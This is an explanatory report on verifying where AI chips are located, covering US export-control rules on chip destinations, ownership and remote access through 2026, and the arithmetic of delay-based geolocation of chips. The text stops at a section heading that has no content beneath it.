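# Verifying Where AI Compute Is Located

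## What a location rule has to establish

AI compute is the specialised processors used to train and run artificial intelligence models, along with the servers that hold them and the data centres that power and cool the servers. Several governments restrict where this hardware may go and who may use it. The United States, home to the designers of the most widely used chips, has the most elaborate rules. Such rules have little effect unless someone can check whether the hardware is where its owner claims. Location verification means any method of testing such a claim, from visiting a building and reading serial numbers to timing how long a chip takes to respond to a message.

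AI chips are also called GPUs (graphics processing units) because they were first used for video games. They do many simple calculations at once, and training a model consists mostly of such calculations. The usual reference point is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. Operators seldom use one GPU alone. A common server holds eight, and in the later Blackwell generation Nvidia sells a liquid-cooled system that joins 72 GPUs to 36 conventional processors. Hundreds of thousands of GPUs can work together as one machine.

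### Why governments regulate the chips

AI models and the code that trains them are files that anyone with a copy can duplicate for free. Chips are physical objects, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why they suit regulation. Large-scale AI work needs thousands of chips in a building that draws a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Sellers can refuse to hand chips over. Computing power comes in units that people can count and report. Finally, a few companies control the hard steps of chip production.

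Nvidia, for example, designs chips but owns no chip factories. TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea produce its silicon wafers, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply its memory. Contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the finished products. Most of this happens in Asia, though Nvidia is adding capacity in the United States and Latin America.

The concentration disappears further down the chain. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) attributes 36% of the year's revenue to just two direct customers, but many of the companies that end up using the chips buy them through server builders, system integrators and distributors instead of from Nvidia. Avellar and Grunewald traced these channels in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) and found only a few major distributors, which mostly sell to small resellers scattered around the world.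 A regulator can therefore count chips fairly easily as they leave the factory, but counting them is much harder once they have been sold twice.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) urges governments to start tracking existing chips now, because those chips lack sophisticated built-in ways to report their location. It also urges them to make large computing providers report where their data centres are. It suggests tax incentives for universities and start-ups that move their few chips into large data centres, so that inspectors would later have fewer operators to deal with, but acknowledges that centralising compute may not be politically feasible.

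### One server, five places

A hypothetical server with eight H100s stands in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. Engineers in the United States designed the chips, and a factory in Taiwan fabricated them. A Singapore company runs the server and rents it to a firm with a Chinese parent company. A location rule has to specify which of these places counts as the server's location.

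| Meaning of "where" | Answer for this server | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Where engineers designed the chip | United States | The chip's model |
| Where a factory made it | Taiwan | The factory's production records |
| Where the server stands | Johor, Malaysia | A visit, or a signal timed from a known place |
| Where its operator is based | Singapore | Company registers, the data-centre lease |
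| Where its user, or the user's parent, is based | China | Ownership records, as far up as they go |

All five answers are correct, so a law that barred advanced chips "in China" without defining the phrase would leave a court to guess which one applied. The American rules specify which place counts, but the place differs by purpose, and understanding the rules requires a few terms.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs American controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. An export licence is its permission to send a controlled item to a particular recipient. BIS can also require a licence for later moves, after the item has left the United States. Sending it from one foreign country to another, as in the server's trip from Taiwan to Johor, is a "reexport". Passing it to a new holder or a new use within one country, such as by selling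 it to the company next door, is an "in-country transfer".

For AI chips, the restricted countries are Macau and the members of Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under arms embargo. The list includes China, and US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing a TechCrunch count, puts the group at 22 countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

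Finally, the rules need a measure of computing power. Total processing performance (TPP) is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The hypothetical server has a TPP of about 128,000.

A BIS interim rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and the agency is still taking public comments on it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule's parts, and almost every row of the table appears in them.

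- The place of installation matters because Malaysia is one of five countries, with Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, for which advanced chips now need a licence. The server needs one to enter Johor.
- The operator's home matters because that requirement falls away when the recipient has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, in the United States and the exporter files reports. Replace the Singapore company with the subsidiary of a Texan one and the same server could enter the same room without that licence.
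- The user's home matters because a separate provision, which applies worldwide, requires a licence for chips in any data centre that gives more than 12 million TPP to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country.
- The designer's location matters to chip factories and packaging firms, which face a stricter test when the designer, or its parent, is in one of several listed groups of countries. An American designer with an American parent falls outside it.

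Manufacture in Taiwan makes the least difference. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS kept an older rule under which a foreign-made chip subject to American controls stays subject to them when it is built into a foreign-made server.

The provision on users is unusual. Its threshold is 12 million TPP, which takes 94 servers, or roughly 750 H100s, to cross. That many would fit in a single room, which weakens the argument that big AI installations are easy to spot from outside. The servers need not even share a room, since the rule adds together data centres that pool their computing resources. An operator can also cross the threshold without moving any chips. National Law Review notes that if the operator replaces an Australian tenant with a Chinese-owned one, chips that have been in place for a year may need authorisation. According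 to its announcement, BIS (2026) wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments. The second of the four reasons for regulating chips does not hold here, because a seller can keep a chip out of someone's hands and still fail to keep that person from using it over a network.

Ordinary accounts also show the gap between these meanings. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, customers with billing addresses in Singapore brought in $23.7 billion, or 18%, of Nvidia's revenue, according to Voronoi's *Nvidia Sales Revenue by Geographic Distribution (2010–2024)*. Nvidia explained that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoices, and that shipments there came to less than 2% of the total. The company later began sorting revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, and its *Segment Information* recalculates the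 same year on that basis. Singapore now falls within "Other", which covers everywhere except the United States, Taiwan and China and totals $4.4 billion. China's figure is $25.0 billion by headquarters, up from $17.1 billion by billing address. These differences are not evidence of smuggling, since a Chinese company may lawfully buy chips for use elsewhere if it has whatever licence the sale needs. But anyone who quotes a figure for "sales to Singapore" or "sales to China" has to say how location was determined. Even for the headquarters figures, Nvidia warns that the end customer and the shipping destination may be somewhere else.

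### Claims, evidence and who checks

Verification starts with a claim specific enough to turn out false. "We comply with US export law" is too vague, but "The eight chips with these serial numbers are in this building in Johor today" is specific enough because it specifies the objects, the place and the time.

Evidence for the claim is anything that would probably look different if the claim were false. A photograph of the building is poor evidence, since the building would look the same with its racks empty. A delivery receipt is better, but it covers only one day. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the government's own files have a similar weakness. Licence applications and export filings show what companies have shipped, not what is in a building now. General record-keeping rules do not require owners to keep an inventory either, so an inspector in Johor could have no reliable list to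 compare with the racks. They argue that the visit might still be worthwhile, because the inspector could find that the building is too small to hold the thousands of chips expected there.

The verifier gathers the evidence and judges it. Avellar and Grunewald consider three candidates: BIS itself, the exporting company, and an independent auditor accredited by BIS. BIS has the authority but few resources. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the whole bureau for fiscal year 2027, which the two researchers think would still be too little. By comparison, Nvidia alone sold $193.7 billion of data-centre products in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. The exporter already knows its customers but has an incentive to keep selling to them. No accreditation scheme for auditors exists yet.

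The same two researchers define verification as obtaining information that settles, with high confidence, whether someone has broken export controls. They divide it into three jobs: checking where chips are, who has acquired or is using them, and what the computing power is for. An auditor who succeeds at one job learns little about the others. For example, proving that every chip the Singapore company bought is still in Johor would not show whether the company is breaking the rule on remote access, because that depends on who owns its tenants.

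For a long time, regulators could not even establish where a chip was. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) wrote that nobody could know a chip's location or owner once it had left the exporter. They said advanced chips were easy to smuggle and listed verifying their location as an unsolved problem. They also saw a use for location checks outside export control, since cloud customers could confirm that a provider was processing their data in accordance with local law. Their description is now partly out of date. Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have built a rudimentary location check for the H100, and that Nvidia has confirmed it is working on one too. Finding out who owns or rents a chip still depends largely on company records and sellers' checks on their customers.

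### Two ways to be wrong

A check can miss a violation by passing a diverted chip, meaning one moved to a place or user that its licence or the law does not allow. The violation then continues. A check can also flag a chip that has not moved, which wastes the time of investigators and an honest operator and may lose the operator its next delivery.

Some invented numbers show how the two interact. Suppose a country holds 10,000 controlled chips, of which smugglers have diverted 200, and a check flags 90% of the diverted chips and mistakenly flags 2% of the compliant ones. It catches 180 diverted chips and misses 20, but it also flags 196 compliant chips, so slightly more than half of its alarms are false. If smugglers had diverted only 20 chips, the same check would produce 18 correct alarms and about 200 false ones. Where diversion is rare, a flag is a reason to look again but very weak grounds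 for a penalty. This is part of the case for the layered approach that Avellar and Grunewald recommend, with a cheap remote check that runs continuously, video inspection when something looks wrong, and in-person visits for the cases that matter most.

The first error is less serious than it sounds. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check is worth having if it makes evasion more expensive, even when a determined smuggler can beat it. A simple calculation supports this, at least for smugglers motivated by money. Let *G* be the profit from a successful diversion, *L* the loss if the authorities catch it, and *p* the chance that they do. Diversion pays only while (1 − *p*) × *G* is greater than *p* × *L*, so it stops paying once *p* passes *G* / (*G* + *L*). If getting caught costs three times the profit, that point is 25%, so a check that misses almost three diversions in four would still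 make diversion unprofitable.

That result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the buyer cares about money, but a buyer backed by a government may accept losses that would ruin a reseller. The second is that *L* is large, which no check can guarantee, because a check only detects violations and somebody then has to investigate and impose the penalty. BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but arresting anyone requires the Justice Department to bring an indictment and, for a suspect abroad, to obtain extradition. For a small reseller in a country that will not extradite, *L* may be little more than the price of the confiscated chips, and then the chance of detection has to be far higher than 25% to deter the reseller.

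## Rules by country and rules by customer

The first American controls on AI chips depended on the destination of the shipment. BIS released them on 7 October 2022 and phased most of them in over the next two weeks, as Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* (2022) describes. They targeted Chinese chip factories and supercomputers. Exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, and they could usually tell from the delivery address whether this requirement applied.

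Over the following year, BIS saw Chinese entities using third countries to divert or access restricted chips, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). BIS responded with a revision, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023 and extended the licence requirement to more than 40 countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Many of these came from Country Groups D:1 and D:4, US lists of countries that raise national security and missile technology concerns. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that BIS would normally approve licence applications for sales to the newly added countries and normally refuse them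 for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of group D:5.

Since the 2023 revision, an exporter has also needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world for a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS wanted to stop Chinese firms from collecting chips through their foreign subsidiaries. Singapore was on none of the lists, so an exporter could deliver to a Singaporean firm without a licence but needed one to deliver to a Beijing company's subsidiary there. Exporters therefore had to trace a recipient's ownership up to its ultimate parent.

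It was less clear whether these rules covered a Chinese company that bought no chips and rented time on someone else's. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, ranking far higher than the size of their economies would suggest, and that data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers. On the ChinaTalk podcast episode *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds. He estimated that Malaysia had recently added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. These are one analyst's spoken estimates, and he acknowledged that Microsoft and other American companies accounted for some of the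 Malaysian building.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to address both renting and smuggling by controlling how much computing power could accumulate in each country. It published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes three groups of countries. The United States and its closest partners had almost unrestricted access to American chips. China, Russia, Iran and the other embargoed countries had none. Dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel, Poland and the UAE, each had a cap on the total TPP that operators without special approval could install there. For most of these countries, the cap was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

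The cap had exceptions. A customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. A company from the middle group could apply to become a "national validated end user". Hughes Hubbard & Reed calculate that this status would have given it access to more than six times its country's cap. Large cloud companies from the United States and its closest partners could apply for a similar worldwide status, but BIS allowed them to put at most 7% of their total AI computing power in any one middle-group country and at most 25% outside the United States and its closest partners. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

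Suppose an American cloud company had owned a million H100s. It could have placed at most 70,000 of them in Malaysia and 250,000 outside the closest partners, and would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. To check the Malaysian figure, BIS would have needed to know how many chips the company had in Malaysia and how many it had worldwide. If the company had reached its Malaysian limit and then retired 200,000 old chips in Texas, the limit would have fallen to 56,000, and the company would have exceeded it without sending any more chips abroad.

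Critics objected to the rationing itself. Hughes Hubbard & Reed compares it to Allied rationing in the First World War and warns that it made importers in the same country race for a limited quota. A university in Poland could have lost its chips to a cloud company that ordered earlier, though nobody suspected either of helping China. Defenders could answer that ownership checks alone would miss well-disguised buyers who divert chips, while a cap limits the damage even if every check fails.

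Nobody tested that argument, because BIS never enforced the rule. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* (2025), but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce it. The announcement left some exporters unsure whether the 2023 ownership test had also been dropped, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the test had applied continuously since November 2023.

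### Five countries and the UAE

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally repeals and replaces the Diffusion Rule, brings back licence requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A separate part changes the duties of chip foundries. The text uses "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" because an executive order changed the terms.

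The table shows how American rules have treated an advanced chip for a local company with no owner in a restricted country.

| Delivery to | From November 2023 | Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | From November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Licence, normally refused | No access | Licence, normally refused |
| UAE | Licence, normally approved | National cap | Licence, unless every party has prior approval |
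| Malaysia | No licence | National cap | Licence, decided case by case |
| Poland | No licence | National cap | No licence |

The row for China needs qualifying because BIS began to consider some sales there case by case in January 2026, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as a limited pathway for lower-performance chips.

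BIS chose the five new countries because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. When reviewing an application, it will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates with American enforcement, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An application involving an honest buyer in Thailand can therefore fail because of the Thai government's conduct. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries, and BIS says it will consider import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion.

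The exemption for buyers with an American parent depends on a monthly report from the exporter. According to Greenberg Traurig, the report includes every party and its parent companies, the final destination, any further end users, the date, and the product name, TPP and quantity. These reports could help with verification because BIS lacks an inventory for its inspectors to check against, and a monthly list of products and quantities would be a start on one. But the reports would cover only deliveries to American-owned buyers in five countries. The items Greenberg Traurig lists also do not include serial numbers, so an inspector could count H100s but could not tell whether they were the ones delivered.

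In July 2026 BIS relaxed its controls on exports to the UAE, covering AI chips, commercial satellites and certain military items (Gulf Times, *US makes it easier to export certain military items*, 2026). According to Hawkins's *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* (2026), the change opened the way for the Emirati government to get AI chips without a licence. The November rule keeps this special treatment within a general requirement. Chips for the UAE need a licence unless the transaction involves only certain pre-approved entities (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). This is the easiest part of the rule for an exporter to check, because it only has to compare the parties' names with a list. The American government does the harder job of deciding beforehand who belongs on that list.

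### Twelve million TPP

The remote-access provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, applies in every foreign country, including close allies. Any supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that its chips will go to a data centre over the 12 million TPP threshold. Katten names 24 restricted countries besides Macau, while National Law Review counts 22, so a supplier has to consult the current official list.

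The threshold measures the computing power that restricted-country companies can use. The size of the building does not matter. A hall with 10,000 H100s stays below the threshold if its Chinese-owned tenants can use only 700 of them, while a hall with 800 goes over it if they can use them all. Taking an H100 as 16,000 TPP, the sums are:

| Hardware available to restricted-country companies | TPP | More than 12 million? |
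|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s | 11.2 million | No |
| 800 H100s | 12.8 million | Yes |
| 4 Nvidia GB200 racks (288 GPUs) | 10.4 million | No |
| 5 Nvidia GB200 racks (360 GPUs) | 13.0 million | Yes |
| 3 Nvidia GB300 racks (216 GPUs) | 11.7 million | No |
| 4 Nvidia GB300 racks (288 GPUs) | 15.6 million | Yes |

National Law Review uses the more exact figure of 15,832 TPP for an H100. By that figure, 758 GPUs cross the threshold, which is 95 eight-GPU servers instead of 94. As chips improve, it takes less hardware to exceed a limit fixed in TPP, and four cabinets of current equipment now exceed this one.

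Law firms call the threshold low, and it is less than half the amount a customer could have received each year without a licence under the Diffusion Rule. Whether it is too low depends on what someone could do with 12 million TPP. Dividing that by 16, the bit length of the numbers commonly used in training, gives 750,000 trillion operations per second. At that rate a computer would need about 154 days to do 10^25 operations, the amount of training at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Real training runs might reach 40% of peak speed, which would lengthen this to about a year. So a company just under the threshold could train a model of that size, but slowly, and it would be far behind American developers with hundreds of thousands of newer chips. The same hardware could run an existing model for many users, and BIS lists both training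 and running models among its concerns.

TPP measures speed, but the total computing a customer gets also depends on how long the rental lasts. A Chinese company that rents 400 H100s for two months gets as much computing as one that rents 800 for one month, but only the second rental exceeds 12 million TPP.

BIS adds sites together only if they are "linked data centers", meaning their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". A digital link is enough, without a dedicated cable. Suppose a company rents a Chinese-owned firm 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 in Jakarta. If the sites are separate, each provides 6.4 million TPP and neither needs a licence under this section. If the company's software can shift the firm's work between them, the total is 12.8 million and both are covered.

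Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds no clear answer in the rule on whether an operator must combine separate customers. If the Johor site rented 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese-owned firms, Katten's advice to keep a total for each customer group would keep both firms under the threshold. An operator that wants to be safe has to add them together and apply for a licence. The reverse case may be a gap, because a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators and have 56 million TPP without any operator crossing the threshold. Separate clusters are a poor way to train one large model, but they work well for serving many users. BIS could argue that the tenant's own connections between the five sites make them "linked", but the definition seems to describe data centres that work together.

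Section 744.24 does not require a licence if the data centre provides computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", software that ranks or suggests products and content, and the supplier reports the arrangement. A system that generates text, images, code or other new content does not qualify. Katten points out that the rule's introduction seems to contradict this exclusion by requiring operators who serve recommender systems to get a licence after 90 days. Even without that contradiction, the exclusion would be hard to check, because the same GPUs could recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night without changing owner, tenant or rack.

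The rule also leaves out data centres in the United States, because it applies to chips going to foreign ones. As National Law Review notes, it therefore does not cover computing power that a Chinese company rents there. One defence of this is that American authorities have more leverage over an operator in Virginia than over one in Johor. But if the danger is what the customer does with the computing power, it is the same wherever the chips are.

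### A server that never moves

Replacing an Australian tenant with a Chinese-owned one can bring installed chips under section 744.24, even if nobody moves the hardware, because BIS treats a switch from a permitted use to one that the section restricts as an in-country transfer. Whoever has the chips at that point must obtain the licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that this applies even to an operator that took no part in the original export.

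By the same reasoning, the operator could need a licence without making any decision. If the Australian tenant stayed but a Chinese group bought it, the tenant's ultimate parent would be in a restricted country, and the operator might learn of the sale from news reports.

To inform operators of this duty, BIS requires a supplier who ships chips without a licence to tell the recipient that a later change to the restricted use will need BIS's authorisation. Katten says the notice must be in writing. Recipients whose chips arrived before the rule got no such notice.

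Operators that already had restricted-country customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates that the deadline is 17 February 2027 and notes that the operator must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. The provision refers to a "significant volume" of computing power but does not define the term. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers that BIS means the 12 million TPP threshold.

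WilmerHale notes that section 744.24 has no exception for data centres run by American companies. So although the Texan subsidiary can bring chips into Johor without the five-country licence, it needs a licence under section 744.24 before it rents 800 of them to a Chinese-owned firm.

### Whether BIS has the authority

For years BIS told cloud companies that export law did not cover renting out computing power. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, the agency reasoned that the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the new rule considerably narrows this position but does not abandon it.

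BIS calls the new section a "logical extension" of existing controls. The older ownership test, in its 2023 text, covers chips sent "for" an entity from a restricted country. In the introduction to the November rule, BIS argues that this always covered chips delivered to such an entity and also cases in which the entity was the real purchaser, or was the "exclusive or primary" remote user with more than half of the data centre's computing power. BIS says that anyone who broke the requirement on this reading should report themselves.

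The older test and the new threshold cover different arrangements. If a hall has 1,000 H100s and a Chinese-owned firm rents 700, the firm's 11.2 million TPP is under the new threshold. But BIS would apply the older test because the firm rents 70% of the hall. If the hall has 10,000 H100s and the firm rents 800, its share is only 8%, but section 744.24 applies. An operator that keeps every customer under 750 H100s may therefore still be subject to the older test.

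National Law Review mocks BIS's claim that the older rule had plainly covered remote use all along, and Holland & Knight puts the word "clarification" in quotation marks. Their complaint about notice is fair. The BIS advice available in 2024 was that a provider of computing power exports nothing to the user, and the 2023 text did not mention a 50% test. BIS's conduct in 2026 also fits poorly with its claim. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* (2026), the agency told bona fide data-centre operators that its guidance on the ownership test did not require them to stop using their chips until further notice.

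The proposed Remote Access Security Act also counts against the view that BIS already has the power to restrict access to chips through cloud services. Congress described the bill as an expansion of the agency's authority to do so, and WilmerHale reports that BIS lobbied for it, apparently because it thought a change in the law was necessary. The bill has some bipartisan support but has not passed. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since an agency may ask for a clearer statute even if it believes the old one is sufficient. Still, it would be awkward for BIS to tell a court that it had always had a power it recently asked Congress for.

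How much the dispute matters depends on when the chips were shipped. BIS has its strongest case for chips that suppliers ship from now on, because the control applies to a physical chip on its way to a buyer, and export licences ordinarily can depend on the buyer's intended use. This is consistent with the 2009 advice, which dealt with whether the provider exports anything to its user and left open whether someone else may export chips to the provider. The case is harder for chips that were already abroad before 19 November 2026, because BIS has to treat a new tenant as a transfer. The definition of a transfer supports BIS, since it mentions a change of use, but WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift. BIS's claim is weakest for sales between 2023 and 2026, when companies could rely on the agency's own advice.

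BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this as evidence that the agencies disagreed.

BIS's case on the merits is that banning a Chinese company from buying 800 H100s does little to limit its computing power if it can use the same chips every day from an office in Shanghai. The agency lists weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the possible uses of rented computing power. National Law Review, despite its mockery, agrees that chip imports rose in neighbouring countries as Chinese customers turned to renting. The rule also covers a customer's customers, because otherwise a Chinese company could hire an Australian firm to rent the chips and train the model for it.

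Most published criticism so far comes from law firms whose clients will have to comply, so it covers cost and ambiguity better than whether the rule will work. Operators that have never had a Chinese customer must also collect ownership records to buy their next server, so some of the costs would be wasted even if the rule worked perfectly.

### Who has to prove what

Rules by country and rules by customer depend on different facts, and the person who has to establish the relevant fact cannot always observe it.

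| Rule | Fact that decides it | Who has to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Destination licence | The country of delivery | The exporter or reexporter, before shipping |
| Ownership test of 2023 | Where the recipient's ultimate parent has its headquarters | The exporter |
| National cap (never enforced) | How much computing power the country already has | BIS, from a running total |
| Company share limit (never enforced) | Where all of a company's chips are | The company |
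| Exclusion for American-owned buyers | That the ultimate parent is American | The exporter, with monthly reports |
| Section 744.24 | How much computing power restricted-country companies can use, directly or through others | The supplier at the sale, the operator afterwards |

For a destination licence, the delivery address only shows where the chips are supposed to go. Someone can check whether they arrived and stayed by visiting the building or timing a signal from it. Neither method would help with section 744.24, which depends on who the tenants are. The evidence for that is in contracts, company registers and the operator's records of who used which machines.

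Suppliers do not have those records, so BIS expects them to obtain information from the foreign data centre about how it checks its customers. The checks must cover direct and indirect control as well as ownership, so a joint venture could raise a question if a Chinese company held 40% of the shares and appointed most of the directors. Under American export law, "knowledge" already includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS now also presumes that a supplier knows about the restricted use if the data centre refuses to provide enough information, or cannot, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before it ships. Suppliers therefore no longer benefit from not asking, and one can need a licence because its customer keeps bad records, even if none of the tenants is Chinese.

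After the sale, the supplier has few ways to see who rents the machines, and the operator has the duty to watch for changes. The operator depends on what its tenants tell it about their owners and customers. Katten suggests contracts that ban use on behalf of restricted-country companies and give the operator rights to audit, suspend and terminate. A tenant that has concealed its owner will still sign such a contract, but an audit clause gives the operator a way to discover the concealment.

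BIS's leverage over the operator comes mostly from controlling future chip shipments. The agency threatens "future export restrictions" on data centres that keep serving large restricted-country customers without a licence after the 90 days. This is a serious threat to a cloud company that wants to replace its GPUs every few years, but a much weaker one to a company set up to buy one batch of chips, rent them to a single Chinese customer and close when they wear out.

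## Measuring a chip's distance by signal delay

A destination licence depends on where the hardware is, and a regulator can check this remotely by timing how long a chip takes to answer a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer means the chip is near whoever sent the message. Engineers call this method delay-based location verification. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argued for using it on export-controlled hardware.

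The method needs a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, and it has five steps.

1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, a fresh random number, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
4. The landmark converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
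5. The verifier compares that distance with the site where the owner registered the chip.

The number has to be random because an owner who could predict it could have the chip reply early, making it look closer than it is. Only the landmark's clock matters, so tampering with the chip's clock doesn't help the owner. The result depends on the key staying secret, since a computer in Singapore with a copy could answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

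An unsigned proposal, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, builds on the IAPS report and interviews with seven academics, adding practical details. Most GPUs cannot run the exchange, so the server's conventional processor has to pass the messages along. Data centres usually block messages from unknown computers, so the owner has to let the landmarks through. Each landmark would time about 20 exchanges and keep the fastest, because network traffic can only slow a message down.

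### From milliseconds to kilometres

The conversion in step 4 uses one formula:

*D* ≤ *v* × (*T* − *p*) / 2

*D* is the distance between landmark and chip, *v* the speed of the signal, *T* the round-trip time and *p* the time the chip spends processing the challenge. The formula divides by two because the signal travels out and back. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in glass fibre. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore adds about 150 km to the chip's maximum possible distance at the vacuum speed, or about 100 km at the fibre speed.

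The landmark cannot measure *p*, so it has to use an assumed value, and if that value is too high, a chip beyond the calculated limit can pass. For example, subtracting 0.5 ms from a 2 ms reply lowers the limit from 300 km to 225 km, but an owner who got the chip to sign in 0.1 ms could keep it 285 km away and still pass. The cautious choice is to subtract nothing, or only the shortest time the hardware could take.

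The speed of light in ordinary fibre gives tighter distance limits than the vacuum speed, and IAPS uses it by default, but radio links and lasers between satellites carry signals at close to the vacuum speed. So do hollow-core fibres, although Cho, Weinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Selection of Landmarks for Efficient Active Geolocation*, note that these do not yet work over long distances. An owner with such a link might be able to place a chip farther away than a limit based on ordinary fibre allows. IAPS doubts that many would try, since converting the signal from fibre to radio and back also takes time. The vacuum speed is safe to use because it doesn't depend on the owner's equipment.

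Some researchers use even lower speeds, which they estimate by timing messages between computers at known locations. Queues and indirect routes slow real messages, which seldom approach 200 km per millisecond.

| Assumed speed | Where the figure comes from | Limit for a 2 ms reply | What could beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 km/ms | Light in a vacuum | 300 km | Nothing |
| 200 km/ms | Light in ordinary fibre | 200 km | A radio or laser link |
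| 153 km/ms | The fastest connection that Cho and colleagues measured among 780 computers | 153 km | A more direct cable |
| 133 km/ms | A 2006 estimate of the internet's usual speed | 133 km | A very good ordinary connection |

A more direct cable is easy to get. Telecoms companies lease out unused ("dark") fibre, and IAPS roughly estimates that a line from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdansk in Poland would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. The owner of a large AI cluster could afford that.

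### What a 2 ms reply establishes in Singapore

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a signed reply from a chip after 2 ms. The chip is within 300 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, and a signal needs at least 17 ms to get there and back (2 × 2,600 / 300), so the chip is not in Shenzhen. The nearest Chinese province, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, a round trip of at least 13 ms. Any reply in under 13 ms therefore rules out every data centre on Hainan or the Chinese mainland, and this one took 11 ms less than that.

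The reply does not prove that the chip is in Singapore, because a circle of 300 km around the city also contains Johor and several Indonesian islands and reaches almost to Kuala Lumpur. Since November 2026, an unlicensed move from Singapore to Johor could break American rules, and this test would not detect it.

Hong Kong and Shenzhen are even harder to tell apart. Both are about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a landmark there can't distinguish them. A landmark in the middle of Hong Kong would help little more, because the centre of Shenzhen is about 30 km away and light covers the round trip in 0.2 ms. To show that it was not in Shenzhen, a chip would have to receive the challenge, sign it and get the reply back within that time. Network equipment and the signing could easily take longer, so even a chip across the street from the landmark might fail. A reply after 1 ms would show only that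 the chip was within 150 km, an area that includes Hong Kong, Shenzhen and Guangzhou.

This pair doesn't matter for American chip controls, which treat Hong Kong as part of China, but the same problem arises wherever a permitted city is close to a restricted country. IAPS puts Gdansk about 100 km from Kaliningrad, so a landmark in Gdansk would need a reply within 0.67 ms. Central Seoul is about 40 km from North Korea, so the limit there would be under 0.3 ms.

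### Why a slow reply settles nothing

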